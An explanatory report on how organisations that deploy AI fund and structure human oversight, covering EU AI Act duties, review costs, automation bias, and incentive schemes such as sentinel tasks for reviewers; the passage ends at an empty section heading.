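# Paying for human oversight of AI in the organisations that use it

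## Oversight staff in organisations that use AI

Hospitals, insurers, banks and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, price policies, draft loan decisions and sort benefit claims. The systems make mistakes, so these organisations need people to check individual results, track performance over time and occasionally audit the whole arrangement. This work, usually called human oversight, takes paid staff time and brings in no revenue. The money can come from the organisation itself, a fund shared by several organisations, a fee that users pay on each AI output, or the company that sells the system. How the money reaches the reviewers can also affect how carefully they work.

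### Developers, deployers and cost centres

A developer builds or supplies an AI system, and a deployer uses it in its own work. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that licenses a scan-reading tool is a deployer, while a bank that builds a credit model and runs it under its own name is both a provider and a deployer.

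Oversight staff are the deployer's employees or contractors. They belong to a cost centre, an accounting unit that spends money but books no revenue of its own. A bank's lending desk, by contrast, is a profit centre, because its loans earn interest that a manager can set against the desk's wages. A reviewer who stops a wrongful loan refusal may spare the bank a complaint or a lawsuit, but the accounts do not record lawsuits that were avoided. "Cost centre" is a bookkeeping term that also covers functions such as fire safety, and it implies no judgement of the work's worth.

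### Output review, monitoring and internal audit

In output review, a person checks a single result, such as a draft letter or a flagged scan, against the evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Checking an output before it takes effect can prevent harm that a later check could only repair. The reviewer needs the authority to reject or change the output and enough knowledge of the subject to see when it is wrong. For that reason, the job usually goes to experts in the field or people trained to detect AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025).

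Few deployers with large volumes of outputs can have a person check every one. The share that a person checks is the review rate. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts sampling as practical but warns that people whose cases are not sampled may suffer errors that nobody notices. It recommends a higher review rate where the stakes are high or the system's confidence is low.

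Monitoring staff look at results in bulk, over days or months, for signs that the system has become worse. One common cause is drift, in which incoming cases gradually stop resembling the data the system learned from. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that the correct answers needed for comparison are often late, expensive or unavailable. A bank, for example, learns only after months or years whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have done so.

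Monitoring may run continuously, on a schedule or after a trigger such as a software update. Whoever monitors the system needs access to its logs, a threshold at which somebody must act, and a way to reach the people who can restrict or halt it. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology case, a clinical safety officer tracks the pattern of errors, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor.

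Internal auditors come from outside the operating unit and periodically check whether the system and its reviewers work as claimed. The EDPS proposes questions for external auditors that internal auditors could also ask: whether reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own, whether they have enough time, and whether their training encourages them to challenge the system. Auditors need the right to see the unit's records and to report without going through its manager.

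Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, although their compliance officers also do some of the monitoring because they enforce rules while the system runs. They treat these as roles that one person can combine. A radiologist may use an AI tool, override it and report a recurring fault in the same afternoon. A deployer can therefore be paying for a good deal of oversight by staff with other job titles, which makes the cost hard to see.

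### The duty in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, for judging individuals' creditworthiness and for many medical devices. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The developer can build the necessary measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, so the deployer's staff may have to perform a list of checks that the developer wrote.

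Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no review rate or minimum time per case. It specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

*Article 26*, also from the European Commission's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities if they have reason to think the system poses a risk. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance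 rules already set by financial law. Neither article mentions internal audit.

Neither article provides any money. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so in practice they have to find those resources. Failure to comply can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act. Respondents' worries included money and logistics, but the study's 26% figure does not measure what hospitals spend.

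The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were running late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the stand-alone group covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services.

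The duties do not apply to systems already on the market or in service when they begin, unless the design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that installs a system in mid-2027 and does not significantly change its design could run it for years without coming under Article 26, though data protection and financial law would still apply. The amendment also softened a separate duty on staff training, so deployers that once had to ensure their staff understood AI sufficiently now have to take measures to support that understanding. Its preamble calls for the Commission and member states to help with training and information, which is support in kind for one part of the work.

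### Automation bias and the quality of review

A deployer can assign a reviewer to every output and still catch few errors. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted annotation task were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, expect the problem to grow with use, because each satisfactory result adds to people's trust and serious failures are too rare to reduce it. Their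 paper is a perspective piece without new data, but the mechanism is plausible.

The other reason is the job itself. Review is nominal when a person signs off outputs without the time, evidence or authority to reject them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS describes what happened in two public programmes without these conditions.

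From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019, staff could stop a mistaken debt notice, but many processed notices without proper review, under performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Both schemes used simpler automation than today's AI, but the failures were in staffing and management.

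Review quality therefore needs a measure other than the presence of a reviewer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat review as signal detection, which means telling a real signal from noise. On that view, review quality has two measures: the share of real errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Good review keeps the first high and the second low. Both measures are needed because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, or avoid overturning correct outputs by approving everything.

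People who are better at rejecting wrong AI advice are not always better at accepting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public (3.9% against 9.0%), but did not appear any less reluctant to accept correct advice. The experiment did not test how well either group would notice something the AI had failed to flag.

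### A lender with 100,000 decisions a month

A hypothetical lender uses AI to draft 100,000 loan decisions a month. Staff check 5% of the drafts, spending 6 minutes on each, and their time costs $60 an hour. The 5,000 checks take 500 hours and cost $30,000 a month, or $6 each.

Suppose further that 2% of the drafts are wrong and that the lender picks the ones to check at random. Of the month's 2,000 wrong drafts, about 100 reach a reviewer. If the reviewers correct 60 of these and wrongly overturn 49 of the 4,900 correct drafts, their review quality is 60% and 1%. The share of all errors that they correct is the review rate multiplied by the share they catch:

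0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

The lender corrects 3% of its AI's errors. Of the 1,940 wrong decisions that still go out, reviewers approved 40 and never saw the other 1,900.

The lender could not learn this from the rate at which reviewers agree with the AI, although that figure is the easiest to collect. These reviewers agree in 97.8% of cases, while perfect reviewers would agree in 98% and reviewers who approved everything unread would agree in 100%. The same problem affects a figure the EDPS cites from an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which might reflect blind trust or a system that is usually right. Telling which would require knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong.

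One remedy is the sentinel task, a test case with a known error that the deployer places among the ordinary ones. Airports already use similar software, which inserts images of fictional threats into luggage X-rays and records whether the screener spots them. If the lender added 100 sentinel tasks a month, checking them would take ten hours and cost $600, not counting the cost of writing them. The lender could then estimate the share of errors that the team as a whole catches to within about ten percentage points.

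## What oversight costs and why it is underfunded

The $30,000 a month that the hypothetical lender spends on 5,000 reviews covers only the reviewers' time. The lender also pays for monitoring software, training and audits, which cost about the same however many loans it handles. It loses money through delay too, because a loan waiting for a reviewer earns no interest.

### Reviewers' time, fixed costs and delay

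Reviewers' time is the cost that grows with use. If the lender raised its review rate from 5% to 20%, the bill would rise to $120,000 a month, and checking every draft would cost $600,000.

The cost of oversight depends as much on reviewers' pay as on how much they have to review. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) priced radiologists' time at $4.74 a minute, based on median US pay of $568,327 a year. An AI system looked for mistakes in 1,000 human-written radiology reports, and doctors checked its alerts. The best version cost $5.57 to run and flagged 88 reports, of which 14 contained an error. If a radiologist spent a minute on each alert, the checking would cost about $417, or 75 times as much as running the model. The minute is an assumption, but even at 30 seconds the checking would cost far more than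 the software. A simpler version flagged 192 reports, which would cost $910 to check, and found slightly fewer errors. By raising fewer false alarms, the best version would save nearly $500 in labour, and it also cost about $4 less to run.

Generative AI may also be shifting work from authors to reviewers. Drawing on a panel discussion with people from industry, Tate and Yang estimate in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that a report's author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that generative AI has reversed the proportions. Somebody can now produce a plausible 50-page report in half an hour that an expert then spends hours correcting.

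Those proportions are impressions, and measurements are scarce. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, reviewed 12 deployments and found plenty of checking and correcting but very little information on what it cost. At UCI Health in California, clinicians made 1,804 edits to AI drafts of notes from 200 consultations, about nine per note, but nobody timed the edits. AI does not always add to this work. At a German eye clinic, senior doctors kept reviewing documents after an AI tool was introduced, and revisions did not increase significantly. Wang and Wang also cite a survey of 117 economic evaluations of AI, only 28% of which reported implementation costs.

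Fixed costs weigh most on small organisations. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that a quality management system for one AI product would cost a developer with 100 employees between €264,400 and €401,450 in the first year. A developer with 50 employees would pay about €216,000 to €319,000, or about four-fifths as much, largely because the study assumes that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed. A small clinic that needs the same monitoring software and annual audit as a large hospital has a similar problem.

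The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Some companies told the European Commission that human oversight could do harm where a system has to react very fast, for example to avoid a road accident. The stakes are smaller for the lender. If its average loan is $20,000 and earns a margin of 5% a year, each day that an approved loan waits for a reviewer costs $2.74, almost half the $6 cost of the check.

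### Published estimates

In a study for the Commission while it was drafting the AI Act, Renda and colleagues estimated that human oversight of one AI system would cost €7,764 a year. That includes €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €864 for 27 hours of other staff time at €32 an hour, and €500 for software. With the draft law's other requirements, such as those on training data and record-keeping, the total came to €29,277, or 17% of the €170,000 that the study assumed a typical system was worth.

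The team finished this forecast in April 2021, before anyone knew what the final law would require. Renda and colleagues stress that they had to guess what kind of oversight regulators would accept and how much of it companies already had. Most of the experts at their workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling all the pay would raise the estimated cost of oversight to about €15,000.

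The 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be a tenth of the total, and it applies in full only to companies that do none of the required work already. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) when another research group appeared to apply the percentage to all European spending on AI and arrived at a cost of more than €30 billion.

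The €7,764 figure is also difficult for a deployer to use because it does not depend on how many outputs the system produces. It pays for roughly 220 hours of work a year, while the lender's reviewers put in 6,000. The figure is a better guide to the cost of light monitoring than of output review. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did list the time that users of AI spend on oversight as a separate annual cost.

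*Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes the staffing of a real AI deployment but does not give its cost. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville gave more than 2,400 clinicians an AI tool that drafts notes from recorded consultations. A team of ten supported the launch: the chief medical information officer, a project manager, two analysts, three people who helped clinicians with the records system, a trainer, a data developer and a trainee in clinical informatics. In three months the help desk received 34 requests about the tool.

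The ten people handled roll-out, training and support. The 1,223 clinicians who used the tool checked their own notes, so the cost of review was spread among them, and some said that corrections cancelled out the time the tool saved. Wright and colleagues report that cuts to other note-taking services covered about 40% of the total cost, but they give neither the total nor the salaries. Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for clinical AI*, cite the case as an example of a cost that the vendor's invoice leaves out, whatever unit the vendor bills in. They want hospitals to budget for validation, monitoring and oversight before they compare products.

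A much larger estimate, for an AI developer, comes from a September 2026 proposal on an online forum. It suggested that 1,000 people, at $5 million a month, could read all the suspicious transcripts from the training of a leading AI model. It assumed that training produces 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a month, that an automated monitor flags one in a thousand, and that one person can read a million a month. But reading the 10 billion flagged tokens at that rate would take 10,000 people, ten times the proposed staff. The proposed staff would be enough only if reading software let each person read ten times more than the million, and it is unclear whether the million already includes that gain.

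The budget allows $5,000 a month for each reader and nothing for managers or offices. One commenter, who shared an AI model's analysis without agreeing with all of it, put the true cost at no less than $30 million a month, six times the budget. Even at that cost, the readers would see only what the monitor had flagged.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when the average loss it prevents is greater than the cost of checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an example in which an AI system drafts a short brief containing nine figures from company accounts. Looking up all nine takes 27 minutes. A wrong figure that reaches the client costs ten hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. If a full check catches every error, it breaks even when the share of drafts with an error is:

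27 / 600 = 0.045

Above 4.5% the full check is worth doing, and below that it costs more than it saves.

Human reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. The lender's reviewers correct 60 wrong drafts a month for $30,000, or $500 per correction, so the reviews save money only if a wrong loan decision costs more than $500. But they also overturn 49 correct drafts. If those mistakes do as much harm as the errors the reviewers correct, the reviews remove a net 11 errors, at $2,727 each. The lender might gain more from training its reviewers than from hiring more of them.

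A reviewer can also check part of a draft. In Lijo's mathematical model, each extra minute of looking is less likely to turn up an error than the minute before, and a sensible reviewer stops when another minute would cost more than it saves. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error that is there, c the cost of an error that escapes, and R the cost of repairing one in time. Checking is then worth starting only if the AI's error rate is above:

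q† = κ / (c − R)

With 5 minutes for κ, 600 for c and 10 for R, the threshold q† is 0.85%. When the AI's error rate q is above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), which is about 9 minutes when 5% of drafts are wrong and 12 minutes when 10% are. Reviewers who followed this rule would miss errors in 0.85% of drafts in both cases, because they would spend longer checking the worse system. In this model, a better AI system saves reviewers time but does not make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold. Nobody has confirmed this prediction in human reviewers.

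The rule is only useful to someone who knows the error rate. Lijo tested reviewers that had the wrong rate, but they were AI reviewers, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. When the reviewer had an error rate of 3% of drafts and the true rate was 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. Using the example's figures, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later.

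A deployer therefore has to check many drafts before it can justify stopping review. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.5%, it needs about 67 drafts in a row without an error, which takes about 30 hours to check at 27 minutes each. Sometimes this checking will show that review is unnecessary, so a low review budget does not by itself prove underfunding. One of Lijo's AI drafters made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, and a reviewer who went through 20 of them line by line found nothing to correct.

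### The argument that deployers spend too little

In Lijo's example somebody loses ten hours when an error escapes, but it may not be the organisation that decides whether to pay for the check. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose that 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, that reviewers catch 70% of the errors, that each error does $1,000 of harm, and that a review costs $4. The average review prevents this much harm:

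0.01 × 0.70 × $1,000 = $7

Each review costs the deployer $4 and saves society $7 in harm. If the deployer bears only 20% of that harm, it gains $1.40 from each review, for a net loss of $2.60. It would have to bear about 57% of the harm to break even.

The gap also gives the deployer a reason to stop review too early as AI improves. With these numbers, review benefits society more than it costs until the error rate falls to about 0.6%, but the deployer would rather stop at 2.9%.

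The 20% is an invented figure, and how the loss is actually split between the organisation and others depends on the kind of error. A bank that approves a bad loan loses its own money. When it wrongly refuses a good applicant, it loses some interest, and the applicant may lose a house. The argument from externalities is therefore strong for wrongful refusals but weak for bad approvals, even within the same bank.

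A deployer may also underestimate what it gains from oversight, because prevented errors leave little trace. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts, most of them in the United States, for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025). One expert recalled a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice. Another described how several nurses might each see a tool fail once on the same kind of patient, months apart, and each take it for a one-off. Because patients are already ill, it is hard to tell whether software made one worse.

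Monitoring can reveal such losses. Wang and Wang report that at UW Health in Wisconsin, the accuracy of diagnosis coding in AI-drafted notes fell from 79% to 35% after someone changed a template. The staff who monitored the tool noticed the fall, redesigned the template and retrained users. A hospital with the same fault but no monitoring would have had no evidence that it needed to spend anything.

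Some organisations may prefer not to know whether their AI systems have faults. A deployer that discovers a fault has to repair it, suspend the system or answer for the consequences, while one that never looks can sometimes plead ignorance. Owens and colleagues call this strategic ignorance, a term they take from the sociologist Linsey McGoey, and argue that it shields hospitals from liability. There is little evidence that organisations avoid looking for this reason. The study's interviewees said that colleagues knew about bias and declining performance and put them aside, but they attributed this to a fear of being "left behind". The link to liability comes mainly from earlier research on other subjects, and ignorance would offer less protection under a law that penalised the failure to look.

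The fear of being left behind is better documented in the interviews, and it fits how organisations reward managers. Tate and Yang quote a senior manager at a multinational who aims to use AI to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. A manager with such a target gets credit for the saved hours immediately, while the errors turn up later, perhaps in another department. Reviewers respond to their own incentives, which depend on how the deployer pays them.

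Owens and colleagues call the result in hospitals a "responsibility vacuum", in which many professions have a part in AI but none takes charge of maintaining it. A machine-learning researcher said that monitoring was not a researcher's role and that hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed by old software to take it on. Other interviewees doubted that doctors had the time or technical knowledge to do the monitoring. The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic hospital said that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had then started with yearly checks. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic institutions that build their own AI.

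The study is small. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, and all of the interviewees did some academic research and were describing their own workplaces. Owens and colleagues do not claim that the findings hold elsewhere, and they did not examine budgets. The interviews are good evidence that people close to hospital AI regard monitoring as neglected, but they cannot show how much money is missing or which of the causes matters most.

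The causes of underfunding call for different remedies. If deployers overlook their own losses or reward managers for the wrong things, better records and management would lead them to spend more out of self-interest, but would not remove the externality. A well-run deployer with perfect information would still decline the $4 review in the example, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

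### Deployers' own reasons to pay

Poor oversight can also delay or end an AI project, and the deployer bears the loss. In ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, Enza Iannopollo of the research firm Forrester argues that companies which neglect governance (approvals, audits, human review and similar controls) often fail to get beyond a pilot. David Menninger of ISG, another research firm, says that adding the controls late can delay a launch by months. ISG studied 1,200 uses of AI and found that about a third had reached production. Finishing a project would on average cost twice as much as the company had already spent.

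Those figures do not show how many projects stalled because they lacked oversight, and both firms sell research and advice to companies that are adopting AI. Still, some deployers seem to see a reason to pay for oversight. ITPro cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI governance software will rise from $275 million in 2026 to $462 million in 2027.

In the worked example, the deployer would need another $2.60 of benefit per review to pay willingly. Reviewers catch an error in 0.7% of reviews, so each error they catch would have to save the deployer a further $371, for instance by keeping a customer or avoiding a suspension of the system. That is plausible for many businesses, but less so for a public agency whose claimants cannot go elsewhere. The deployer's motive to pay is probably also stronger before launch, when a missing control can stop the whole project, than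 during the years of routine review that follow.

A company's self-interest affects which cases people review, as well as how many. Both analysts advise companies to concentrate human review where the risk is highest, which is sensible when money is short. But a lender that ranks cases by the risk to itself will send its largest approvals to reviewers first, and may never get to the small loans it has wrongly refused.

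## How pay affects a reviewer's effort

A deployer can fund review generously and still get little careful review. It can record how long a draft stayed open on a reviewer's screen, but not how closely the reviewer read it. It also learns little from the results, because the AI's answer is usually right. In the hypothetical lender's case, 98% of the drafts are correct, so a reviewer who approves everything unread rarely makes a visible mistake. Automation bias can make reviewers less careful without their noticing. A reviewer may also decide rationally that a closer look is not worth the effort, and pay affects that decision.

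### Four ways to pay for review

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 of the lender's drafts, two of which are wrong. At the lender's usual standard, careful review takes ten hours, corrects 1.2 of the two errors on average and wrongly overturns about one correct draft. The table compares a careful reviewer's earnings with those of a reviewer who approves every draft without reading it and one who rejects every draft without reading it.

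| Form of pay | Reviews carefully | Approves everything unread | Rejects everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage: $60 an hour for ten hours | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| $6 per draft reviewed | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| $6 per correct final decision | $589 | $588 | $12 |
| $500 per genuine error found | $600 | $0 | $1,000 |

A fixed wage gives the reviewer no financial reason to hurry or to look closely. Pay per draft rewards haste, because a reviewer who skips the reading can get through more drafts and earn more. Volume targets can also encourage salaried staff to rush, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

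If the lender pays for accuracy, the careful reviewer here earns only $1.32 more than the one who approves everything, for ten hours' work. The lender also has to find out which final decisions were correct, which may take a second, better review.

Pay for errors found is the only scheme that rewards the careful reviewer much more than the one who approves everything, but it pays the most to someone who rejects everything. The lender could deduct $50 for every correct draft a reviewer overturns, which would leave the careful reviewer with about $551 and make rejecting everything ruinous. But someone would then have to rule on each disputed draft, and many loan decisions are matters of judgement.

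Rewarding intervention can also do harm when the AI is more accurate than its reviewers. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, discusses an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. By Collins's reading, recruiters without AI were right about 72% of the time, and recruiters with an AI that was 85% accurate were right about 74% of the time. The recruiters with AI would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Paying them to override it more often could have made them less accurate.

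### The contracting paradox

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that paying reviewers for accuracy becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out the problem in a simple model.

The AI gives a wrong answer with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0, which means submitting the AI's answer unread, and 1, which means catching every error. Effort catches an error with probability q(e) and costs the reviewer c(e) in time and concentration. The final output is therefore correct with probability 1 − p + p·q(e). If the deployer pays R for each correct output, the reviewer's expected gain is:

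R × (1 − p + p·q(e)) − c(e)

The reviewer works harder until a little more effort would cost as much as it earned. Writing q′(e) and c′(e) for the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort, that point is where:

R·p·q′(e) = c′(e)

The error rate p appears on the left because effort earns money only when the AI is wrong. Suppose q(e) = e and c(e) = 2.5e² dollars. The condition becomes R·p = 5e, so an effort of 0.8 requires R = $4/p. That is $40 when the AI errs in 10% of cases and $400 when it errs in 1%.

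The deployer pays this sum on almost every draft, including all those the AI got right by itself. Its expected payment per draft rises from $39.20 to $399.20, although the effort costs the reviewer only $1.60 in both cases. The payment per error caught rises about a hundredfold, from $490 to $49,900. If the deployer could observe effort and pay $1.60 for it, the cost per error caught would rise tenfold, from $20 to $200, because errors would be rarer. The rest of the increase comes from paying for accuracy instead of effort.

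A deployer that left R at $40 would get less effort from the reviewer as the AI improved, and sometimes worse results. If the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 5%, the reviewer's effort would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the share of finished outputs with errors would rise from 2% to 3%. At an AI error rate of 1%, effort would be only 0.08, and 0.92% of finished outputs would have errors. That is lower than the original 2%, but an effort of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.2%.

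The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative writes, in a summary of the research for managers, that a rational company might respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. In the worked example, suppose that 1% of drafts are wrong but every error falls within a recognisable tenth of the drafts. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so the deployer can pay $40 per correct output there and nothing for the rest. The average cost falls from about $399 to $3.92 a draft, and the reviewer catches just as many errors.

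The model assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate, but in practice they respond to the rate they believe it has. If R is $40 and the true error rate is 10%, a reviewer who believed the rate was 5% would put in half the intended effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misperceptions determine whether better AI leads to better joint work.

### More elaborate accuracy bonuses

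Yin and colleagues asked whether a different payment scheme could avoid the problem. They first considered all payments that rise linearly with the number of correct outputs, including schemes that check only a random sample. Keeping effort above a given level requires an expected payment of at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case.

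They then considered any payment that depends only on accuracy and never falls as accuracy rises. This covers bonuses for reaching a target and for agreeing with other reviewers. For a reviewer who values every dollar equally, the minimum is now proportional to log(1/p). It still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but much more slowly. When p falls from 10% to 1%, 1/p rises tenfold but log(1/p) only doubles.

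The proof of the logarithmic bound requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. A deployer that knows the current rate and can rewrite the contract has more options. In the worked example where p is 1%, a batch of 10,000 drafts would contain about 100 errors if nobody read it and about 20 after an effort of 0.8. The deployer could offer a $22,000 bonus for the batch, paid only if 28 or fewer errors remained. The reviewer's best choice would then be an effort of about 0.8, and the bonus would cost just over $2 a draft.

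This contract depends on the number of errors left in 10,000 drafts, which the deployer does not know. The deployer would also have to rewrite the contract whenever the AI improved. At an error rate of 0.1%, only about ten drafts in the batch would be wrong, and the reviewer could collect the $22,000 without reading any of the batch.

Neither bound applies to a bonus for correcting a genuine AI error, because that bonus depends on what the AI got wrong as well as on the final result. With p at 1%, a $400 bonus per corrected error gives the reviewer the same incentive as $400 per correct output. The deployer pays the bonus on only 0.8% of drafts, so it costs an average of $3.20 a draft, compared with $399.20 when paying per correct output. The remaining difficulties are practical. The deployer has to confirm every claimed error, the bonus has to grow as errors become rarer, and a large bonus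 gives reviewers a reason to dispute correct drafts.

### Sentinel tasks as a basis for pay

A sentinel task avoids most of these difficulties because the deployer knows the right answer in advance and decides how often an error appears. The idea of rewarding people for checking predates generative AI. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) designed a contract that gives a monitor a reason to look even when looking takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor saw.

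In Yin and colleagues' scheme, each task is a sentinel with probability ρ, and the reviewer earns a bonus b for answering a sentinel correctly. The reviewer knows both numbers but not which tasks are sentinels. For someone who values every dollar equally, the best effort is where:

ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

Effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $80, then ρ·b is $4 and effort is again 0.8. The reviewer catches 80% of the sentinels, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.8 × $80 = $3.20 per task, whether the AI errs in 10% of cases or 0.1%. Making 1% of tasks sentinels and paying a $400 bonus would produce the same effort at the same average cost, but the reviewer's income would vary more.

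The scheme is still expensive. If the lender's reviewers had these costs of effort, their 5,000 tasks a month would include 250 sentinels, and they would earn $16,000 in bonuses. That is more than half of the current $30,000 wage bill, although the bonuses could replace some of the wages.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated reviewers who labelled survey and protein data. It reached a given statistical precision with roughly 80% less money than the alternatives on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. The model's own equations determined the reviewers' effort, so these savings are not evidence of how people would respond.

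The scheme depends on reviewers being unable to pick out the sentinels. Yin and colleagues suggest that a deployer reuse genuine AI mistakes that reviewers corrected in the past, which look realistic but are limited in number. The deployer can also alter correct outputs, which is easier to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. Partial recognition weakens the incentive but does not remove it. If reviewers think an ordinary-looking task has a 4% chance of being a sentinel, instead of 5%, effort in the worked example falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If they can spot every sentinel before doing any work, they have no financial reason to check the real cases.

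Planted errors also create risks. If a reviewer approves a fictional loan refusal, the lender must stop the letter before it goes out. In a hospital, a false finding in a live patient record could mislead another doctor before anyone removes it. Closed cases reused under invented names are safer, provided the deployer also keeps them out of its performance statistics. The lender's reviewers would also spend 25 hours a month on the 250 sentinels while real applicants waited.

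The deployer can instead recheck a random sample of finished reviews, as regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat did with environmental auditors. Rechecking puts no false cases into circulation, but it is inefficient when errors are rare. If 1% of the AI's drafts contain an error, the deployer would have to recheck about 2,000 drafts to see how reviewers had handled 20 errors.

### Evidence from airport screening

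Airport security has long used planted errors. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how many airports show screeners fictional X-ray images, a method called threat image projection, to measure how well they detect prohibited items. Visual flaws sometimes make the inserted images look unrealistic, so even a mature system has trouble keeping its tests indistinguishable from real cases.

Judging individuals takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, which draws on two studies, recommends combining results until the sample is large enough for statistical analysis. It also recommends using a large library of images that represent the items screeners have to find, and considering how difficult each image is. A small review team would struggle to meet these conditions. If four of the lender's reviewers shared 100 sentinels a month,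 each would see 25. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run could easily score anywhere between 40% and 80% in one month, so a bonus or dismissal based on that score would depend heavily on luck.

Planted images have also shown that screeners' performance can fall during a shift, which pay may not prevent. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, reports a study in which checkpoint screeners with a high workload began to perform worse after ten minutes. The share of prohibited items they detected dropped by 2% and then fell at an increasing rate as the shift went on. A tired screener may miss prohibited items despite wanting the bonus, in which case shorter shifts would help more than a bonus.

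These studies support using planted errors to measure detection. They did not vary screeners' pay, so they cannot show whether a bonus for spotting planted items would make screeners look harder at the real ones.

### Fines, dismissal and professional duty

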